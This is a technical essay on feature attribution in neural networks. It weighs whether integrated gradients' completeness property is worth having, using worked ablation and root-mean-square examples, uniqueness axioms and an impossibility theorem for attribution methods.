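
Layer consistency is worth requiring only if attributions should add up. A commenter on Apollo Research's 2024 post doubted, with low confidence, that they should. The commenter saw no reason to care about the gradient at a baseline such as zero or the mean, and didn't think completeness, the property that attributions add up, was one "we need/want". The commenter also thought that no sensible method achieves completeness, whether for attributions or for dividing credit in general, such as in decision making.

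One of the post's authors replied that completeness keeps attributions normalised, and that unbounded numbers can hardly be called attributions. But the author said they weren't very confident either, and pointed out that the post's title calls integrated gradients only "a decent attribution method".

### What completeness costs and buys

The obvious alternative is ablation, which sets one upstream activation to its baseline and measures how much the receiving unit changes. Each ablation effect answers a clear question, but the effects needn't add up. Two functions with a baseline of zero show what goes wrong on each side:

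| Function | Activations | Output | Ablation effects | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 · x_2 | (2, 3) | 6 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the product, removing either activation brings the output to zero. Completeness halves each effect to 3 so that they add up to the total, but neither removal lowers the output by 3. This supports the commenter. The other function equals x_1 + x_2 until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so either activation is enough. Ablating them one at a time suggests that neither matters, although ablating both removes the whole output. Completeness prevents this conclusion because the attributions must add up to the total, so at least one activation gets credit.

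The argument from normalisation is weaker than it sounds, because ablation effects already have a scale, the units of the receiving activation. Completeness also constrains only the sum of the attributions, not their individual sizes. In the layer normalisation example, one activation received 14.5 and the others together received −13.5, which add up to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the narrower claim that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign, so an attribution of 3 means that the input contributed 3 to the change from F(b) to F(a).

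The commenter's two objections are the same objection. With a single input, a complete method has to attribute F(a) − F(b) to that input, and this difference includes any change in F near the baseline b. A user who wants to ignore F's behaviour near b therefore has to give up completeness.

### Ranking connections and accounting for activations

Bushnaq and colleagues used attributions to rank connections and to find modules, which are groups of features that interact mostly with one another. To find the modules, they divided each connection's score by the smallest score among the connections needed to keep the network accurate, then took the logarithm. Multiplying every score by ten would change neither the ranking nor the modules, so neither use requires the scores to add up to a fixed total.

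Completeness might still help to compare connections into different units, but it makes each attribution depend on the scale of the receiving activation, which is arbitrary. Suppose we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The network's output doesn't change, but the attributions into that unit become ten times larger, and they are complete both before and after the change. Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with scale separately, by multiplying each feature by a measure of how strongly it affects the next layer.

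Speed is not a decisive argument for integrated gradients either. Another commenter asked whether ablation is always faster, and was told that it is faster for measuring one connection but not all of them. With d features in each layer, measuring how every connection affects the network's loss takes d² forward passes with ablation. Integrated gradients takes d forward and d backward passes per integration step. For 1,000 features and ten steps, ablation takes a million forward passes, while integrated gradients takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. However, a user who only wants the effects on the next layer can ablate each upstream feature once and record all the downstream activations, which takes 1,000 passes through one layer.

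Accounting for an activation, however, requires attributions that sum to its difference from the baseline. Suppose a unit is 10 above its baseline and a researcher understands three upstream features, whose attributions are 4, 3 and 1. The researcher can say that these features explain 80% of the difference and look for the remaining 2. Adding up ablation effects instead would give 200% for the product in the table and 0% for the other function.

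This use also needs layer consistency. If the unit had a consistency gap of 2, the attributions would sum to 8 instead of 10, and the researcher would look for a feature that doesn't exist. Even without a gap, percentages can mislead when attributions have different signs. If they are 12, 3 and −5, the largest is 120% of the difference.

### Root mean square scores

A graph of a network needs one score per connection, not one per data point. For n data points x, Bushnaq and colleagues use the root mean square of the attributions:

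E_ij = √( (1/n) × Σ_x A_ij(x)² )

Apollo Research's post leaves out the factor 1/n, which makes no difference to the ranking. Squaring stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling. As an example, take a unit that computes y = x_1 + x_2, with every baseline at zero:

| | Attribution to x_1 | Attribution to x_2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data point | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second data point | −3 | 1 | −2 |
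| Plain average | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Root mean square | 3 | 1 | 3.16 |

The plain averages are complete, since 0 + 1 = 1, but they give no weight to x_1, which causes all the variation in y. The root mean square ranks x_1 first, but its scores add up to 4, which is neither the average of y nor its root mean square. The baselines don't cause this mismatch, because y is 0 when both inputs are 0 and there is no consistency gap. By the triangle inequality, root mean square scores always sum to at least the root mean square of the total being attributed. The two are equal only if the attributions rise and fall together in fixed proportions.

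We can get a complete score for a whole dataset by multiplying each attribution by y before averaging. Then x_1 gets 9 and x_2 gets 1, which add up to 10, the mean of y². But positive and negative products can still cancel. For the data points (1, 3) and (−2, 4), y is 4 and 2, so the products for x_1 are 4 and −4, and x_1 gets zero. Apollo Research tried a related method, attributing measures of a function's overall size, and dropped it after finding counterexamples, including cases of cancellation.

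Apollo Research reports no case in which the root mean square was zero for an obviously important connection, as long as the features were well chosen. Its version for transformers could still produce such a case, because for each receiving token it adds up the attributions to a feature over all the upstream tokens and then squares the sum. If a feature contributes 3 from one token and −3 from another, as it might when a unit compares two positions in a text, the score is zero.

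A third commenter thought that explanations of single data points might be more useful than averages, which can hide details specific to one case. An author replied that on a single data point, the direction that mattered in a layer is always the direction of the activation vector, so every data point would become its own feature. The author added that the threshold for keeping a connection should be low enough to include one that matters on only a handful of data points. The root mean square helps because an attribution of 10 on one data point in 10,000, and 0 on the rest, gives a score of 0.1, compared with 0.001 for the average absolute value.

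Since these scores don't add up, consistent baselines can't make the connections in such a graph sum to anything. They still matter for the underlying single-point attributions, which a researcher may want to check or trace back through several layers. They also affect the scores, because the gap is constant for each unit and cancels when one input is compared with another, but doesn't cancel when it is squared.

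Suppose a sigmoid unit's weighted input comes from one upstream unit and is 0.1 for half of the data and −0.1 for the rest. The sigmoid unit then outputs 0.525 or 0.475, which a linear unit in the next layer receives with weight 1. With zero baselines, the connection into the sigmoid unit scores 0.025 and the connection out of it scores 0.501. The graph shows a strong influence leaving the unit without a comparable one entering it, although the unit's output hardly varies. With the consistent baseline of 0.5 for the sigmoid unit, both connections score 0.025.

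### The argument from coordinates

Apollo Research defends the straight path with its axiom about rotated coordinates. Under this axiom, if the activation vector lies along one axis, that axis should receive the whole attribution. For example, if two activations, x_1 and x_2, both go from 0 to 1, we can instead describe them by their half-sum s, which also goes from 0 to 1, and their half-difference d, which is 0 at both ends. So s should receive the whole attribution.

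If the receiving unit computes s × (1 − 4d²), its output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line, d stays at 0 and gets no credit. If the path switches on x_1 first and then x_2, d rises to ½ and returns to 0. Increasing d lowers the output and decreasing it raises the output, but s is larger on the way back, so d gains more credit than it lost and ends up with ⅓ of the total. Switching on x_2 first gives the same result, so the Shapley–Shubik average over both orders fails the test too. The post's proof sketch uses a similar function, which falls on either side of the line, to rule out every path except the straight one.

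This argument depends on the path being the same curve in space whichever coordinates describe it. A user could instead change the coordinates first and then switch on s and d one at a time. Then d never changes, and Shapley–Shubik passes.

The proof also has a gap that comes from its source. It uses Friedman's theorem to rule out paths that double back, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem can't do this for neural networks. They found the same flaw in two uniqueness proofs from 2020. Adding their axiom about negative attributions, called non-decreasing positivity, to the post's list would exclude these paths. Without it, nobody knows whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is even an average over paths.

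The claim that only the straight line satisfies symmetry also has a gap. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that symmetry applies only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so a path can go straight in that case and bend in all others.

### Four characterisations and no baseline

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the uniqueness claims in 2025 with four sets of axioms:

| Integrated gradients is the only | that satisfies |
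|---|---|
| Path method without doubling back | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| Attribution method | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| Attribution method | Linearity, completeness, no credit for ignored inputs, and symmetric monotonicity |
| Attribution method for smooth functions | A rule for products of powers, and continuity |

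Affine scale invariance means that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Proportionality means that when a function depends only on the sum of its inputs, each input gets a share in proportion to its value. Symmetric monotonicity means that if one function's slope in one input is at least as large as another function's slope in some other input, everywhere between baseline and input, then the first input must get at least as much attribution per unit of change. For ReLU networks, this set needs either a version of symmetric monotonicity without derivatives or non-decreasing positivity as well.

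The rule for powers divides a product's output among its variables in proportion to their exponents. For x_1¹⁰⁰ · x_2 with a zero baseline, x_1 gets 100/101 of the output and x_2 gets 1/101, whereas Shapley values split it equally. By continuity, the rule extends to functions that can be approximated by sums of such products.

Someone who rejects completeness has no reason to accept the assumptions of these theorems. Two of the sets of axioms include completeness, every path method satisfies it, and the rule for powers implies it because the shares of each product add up to the whole. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely. They suggest using the less common axioms to identify where integrated gradients is preferable, as proportionality does when all the inputs are amounts of the same thing.

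None of the four sets of axioms determines which baseline to use, because they only restrict how a method divides F(x) − F(b) for a given x, b and F. Integrated gradients satisfies them for any b. Proportionality is stated for a baseline of zero, but affine scale invariance extends the result to every other baseline.

Affine scale invariance does require the baseline to move with the units. In the earlier example, adding 5 to an activation and adjusting the next bias raised its attribution from 6 to 21, because the baseline stayed at zero. If the baseline also moves from 0 to 5, the attribution stays at 6. We could impose this requirement on the rule for choosing baselines rather than on the attribution method. The dataset mean and propagated baselines would then satisfy it, but always using zero would not.

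### An impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents a more serious challenge to completeness. It examines whether a user can learn from attributions how the output responds when an input changes slightly, for example whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances.

Suppose two models each have a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. One model computes f(x) = x. The other rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The same construction works with many inputs, because a model can ignore all but one of them.

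The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input's attribution depends only on its own function. Two assumptions are needed:

- The baseline, or part of a distribution of baselines, lies outside the small interval around the input that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that interval with straight-line pieces outside it, as moderately large ReLU networks can.

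Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the input. They also bound how well a test can decide between two such behaviours using only the attributions. The test's chance of being right on the hardest model with one behaviour, plus its chance on the hardest model with the other, is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

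This is a worst-case result, but they found similar problems on average. For models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution has a different sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all experiments, integrated gradients was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features the output was sensitive to. A baseline of zero, which was the mean of the rescaled tabular data, generally did worse than a baseline with every feature at its minimum. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

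The theorem need not apply to attribution between adjacent layers, because a single layer is not a rich class of models. As an upstream activation increases, the output of a ReLU or sigmoid unit can move in only one direction, which depends on the sign of the weight. Dividing an attribution by the activation's difference from its baseline gives the weight times an average slope that can't be negative, so the result never has the wrong sign. It can still suggest sensitivity where there is none, if the unit was on for part of the path from the baseline but is off at the input.

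The extent of this protection depends on how much of the network lies between the two layers. In transformers, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest recording activations after each attention and MLP step. An MLP has two weight matrices with an activation function between them. This is enough to build the second model in the example, so the theorem can apply to an MLP step.

The theorem also doesn't cover the usual purpose of attributions between layers, which is to divide up the difference from the baseline. In the example, an attribution of 1 is correct for this purpose in both models, because resetting x to its baseline would lower either output by 1. Deletion tests use the baseline value, which lies outside the interval in the theorem.

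For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on altered inputs. They estimate that, if the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect whether it uses a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Between adjacent layers, each run only evaluates the layer map once, so this is a practical alternative when the user doesn't need a total.
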